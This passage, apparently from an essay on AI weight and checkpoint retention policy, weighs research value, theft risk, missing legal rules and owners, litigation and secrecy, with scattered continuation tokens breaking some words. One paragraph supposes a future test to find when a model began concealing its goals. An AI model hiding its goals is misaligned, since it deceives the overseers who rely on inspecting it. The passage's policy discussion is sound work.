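Researchers have a good argument for keeping intermediate checkpoints, because without them nobody can study how a model changed during training. Two open projects, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, publish these checkpoints as well as finished models, so outsiders can track when an ability appeared or test whether an odd behaviour was there early on. Theft isn't a concern for these projects, because the weights are already public.

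Anthropic makes a related argument about finished models, listing limits on research as one downside of retiring them. However, its promise to preserve weights doesn't cover checkpoints saved during training.

If companies kept checkpoints for their research value, staff would load old ones fairly often. Companies could check this in their access logs, but outsiders can't. ByteDance's resharding figures show that people use stored checkpoints often, but not how old those checkpoints were. If a company's logs showed that nobody had opened a two-year-old intermediate checkpoint, the company could justify keeping it for research only by pointing to future uses.

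The strongest argument for keeping every checkpoint is that it may be useful later. Suppose that in 2028 someone invents a reliable test for whether a model is concealing its goals. A developer might want to run it on a 2026 model at twenty points during training to find out when the concealment began. If the checkpoints were gone, the developer would have to repeat the training run, which might not reproduce the same behaviour. When storage is cheap, a researcher can reasonably want to keep everything, because deletion is permanent.

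The research class in the illustrative schedule, with its expiry date and renewal option, addresses much of this. Asking for an extension takes a few minutes. The expiry date mainly affects checkpoints whose owners have left or lost interest, because those are no longer kept by default.

Nobody will request a renewal to answer a question that nobody has thought of yet. To prepare for such questions, a developer could choose a small set of checkpoints in advance and put it in the archival class. Twelve weekly weights-only copies of the 1-trillion-parameter model take up 24 TB and cost $480 a month at the assumed price, and the developer could keep them offline.

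Researchers studying how abilities develop need checkpoints from the whole run, including the early weeks, while thieves tend to want only the last few. A developer can therefore keep a small number of spaced-out early checkpoints for years at fairly little risk, and delete most of the near-identical ones from the end. The main exception is a study of something that appears only in the final stretch of training, which would need those late checkpoints kept under their own expiry date.

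Open models can also meet some of the research need for checkpoints. A researcher with a general question about how language models learn grammar or arithmetic can probably use Pythia or OLMo. Researchers can't use these models to study skills that only frontier models have, and a developer would most want to keep its own checkpoints for studying those skills.

### No rule and no owner

Developers might lack schedules because no known law sets a retention period for weights. If so, they would probably write only the documents that laws require. Some evidence fits this explanation. Anthropic has published the framework that California's SB 53 requires, and the framework covers how the company protects weights. In its main safety policy, Anthropic says it will address any further legal requirements in separate documents.

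Much of what Anthropic does about weights is voluntary, including its promise to preserve them. The lack of a legal duty removes one source of pressure to adopt a schedule, but it doesn't explain why nobody inside a company has argued for a deletion rule as others argued for preservation.

One possible reason is that deletion isn't anyone's job. Training engineers set the rotation limits, security staff control access, lawyers issue holds, and researchers want to keep checkpoints. If nobody is responsible for the whole process, retention would depend on who launched each job, different teams would keep different numbers of checkpoints, and files would remain after the people who saved them had left.

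There is indirect public evidence that few AI companies run formal retention schedules. Three software packages built around the same Orbax library come with different limits. At ByteDance, users could choose where their checkpoints were saved. RAND accepts, at its second security level, that researchers may have made untracked copies.

One of Anthropic's published goals was to write an internal report on whether changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards, and it had completed the report by April 2026. The company's policy page mentions no similar project for model weights.

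From outside, a company where nobody is responsible for checkpoint retention would look much like one where an executive considered a schedule and decided against it. Only an internal document or a former employee could show which was the case. Still, the absence of anyone in charge fits the evidence at least as well as any other explanation, and cheap storage makes it more likely because people have little reason to take the job on.

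### Fear of destroying evidence

Lawyers may prefer that engineers delete nothing, because AI companies face many lawsuits and OpenAI is already fighting accusations that it destroyed chat logs. If fear of such accusations were the main reason few companies run formal schedules, we would expect companies to have routinely deleted checkpoints before the lawsuits began and stopped afterwards.

OpenAI's history with training data doesn't fit that pattern. By its own account, it has never deleted any training datasets except the two book collections, so it seems to have had no routine disposal even before the copyright suits, when it had less reason to worry about evidence. OpenAI might have treated weights differently, but it would be a little odd to run a careful schedule for models while keeping nearly every dataset indefinitely.

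Fear of litigation better explains why companies keep checkpoints now than why they never wrote a schedule. Legal advice also favors having one, since deletions made under a dated schedule are easier to defend. Rotation is arguably riskier, because its ordinary settings keep deleting old checkpoints during a lawsuit unless somebody changes them. A cautious legal department should want to know about those settings, and might find a written schedule the simplest way to control them.

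### Secrecy

Another possibility is that developers have schedules but don't publish them. If so, their published security documents would probably describe controls in general terms, and their internal practices would occasionally become public when a company makes an announcement or has to answer questions in court.

The first expectation is met. Anthropic says it describes its planned controls only at a high level to protect sensitive details, and it allows itself to redact parts of its published risk reports. Its report on data retention is also internal. When Anthropic promised to preserve released models, thezvi assumed, and hoped, that it was only formalizing an existing practice. This outsider's guess is plausible, but the wording leaves some doubt about internal models, since the promise covers those in significant internal use only "moving forward". Anthropic may not have kept all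 the earlier ones, or may not have wanted to promise more than it had checked.

Security seems a weak reason for hiding a schedule completely. A company could publish its checkpoint classes and retention periods without revealing where the copies are or how to reach them. US government bodies routinely publish their retention schedules. Anthropic has said publicly that it plans to set traps with fake weights, and an entry such as "evaluation checkpoints: one year after retirement" seems no more sensitive than that.

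The best evidence against unpublished schedules comes from the lawsuit over OpenAI's deleted book datasets. When authors asked why the company had destroyed the datasets, an existing schedule would have helped it answer, but published accounts of the dispute don't mention one. This is weak evidence about how companies handle checkpoints in 2026, because it involves one company and datasets deleted in 2022. It does suggest that at least one leading developer was deciding case by case what to destroy.
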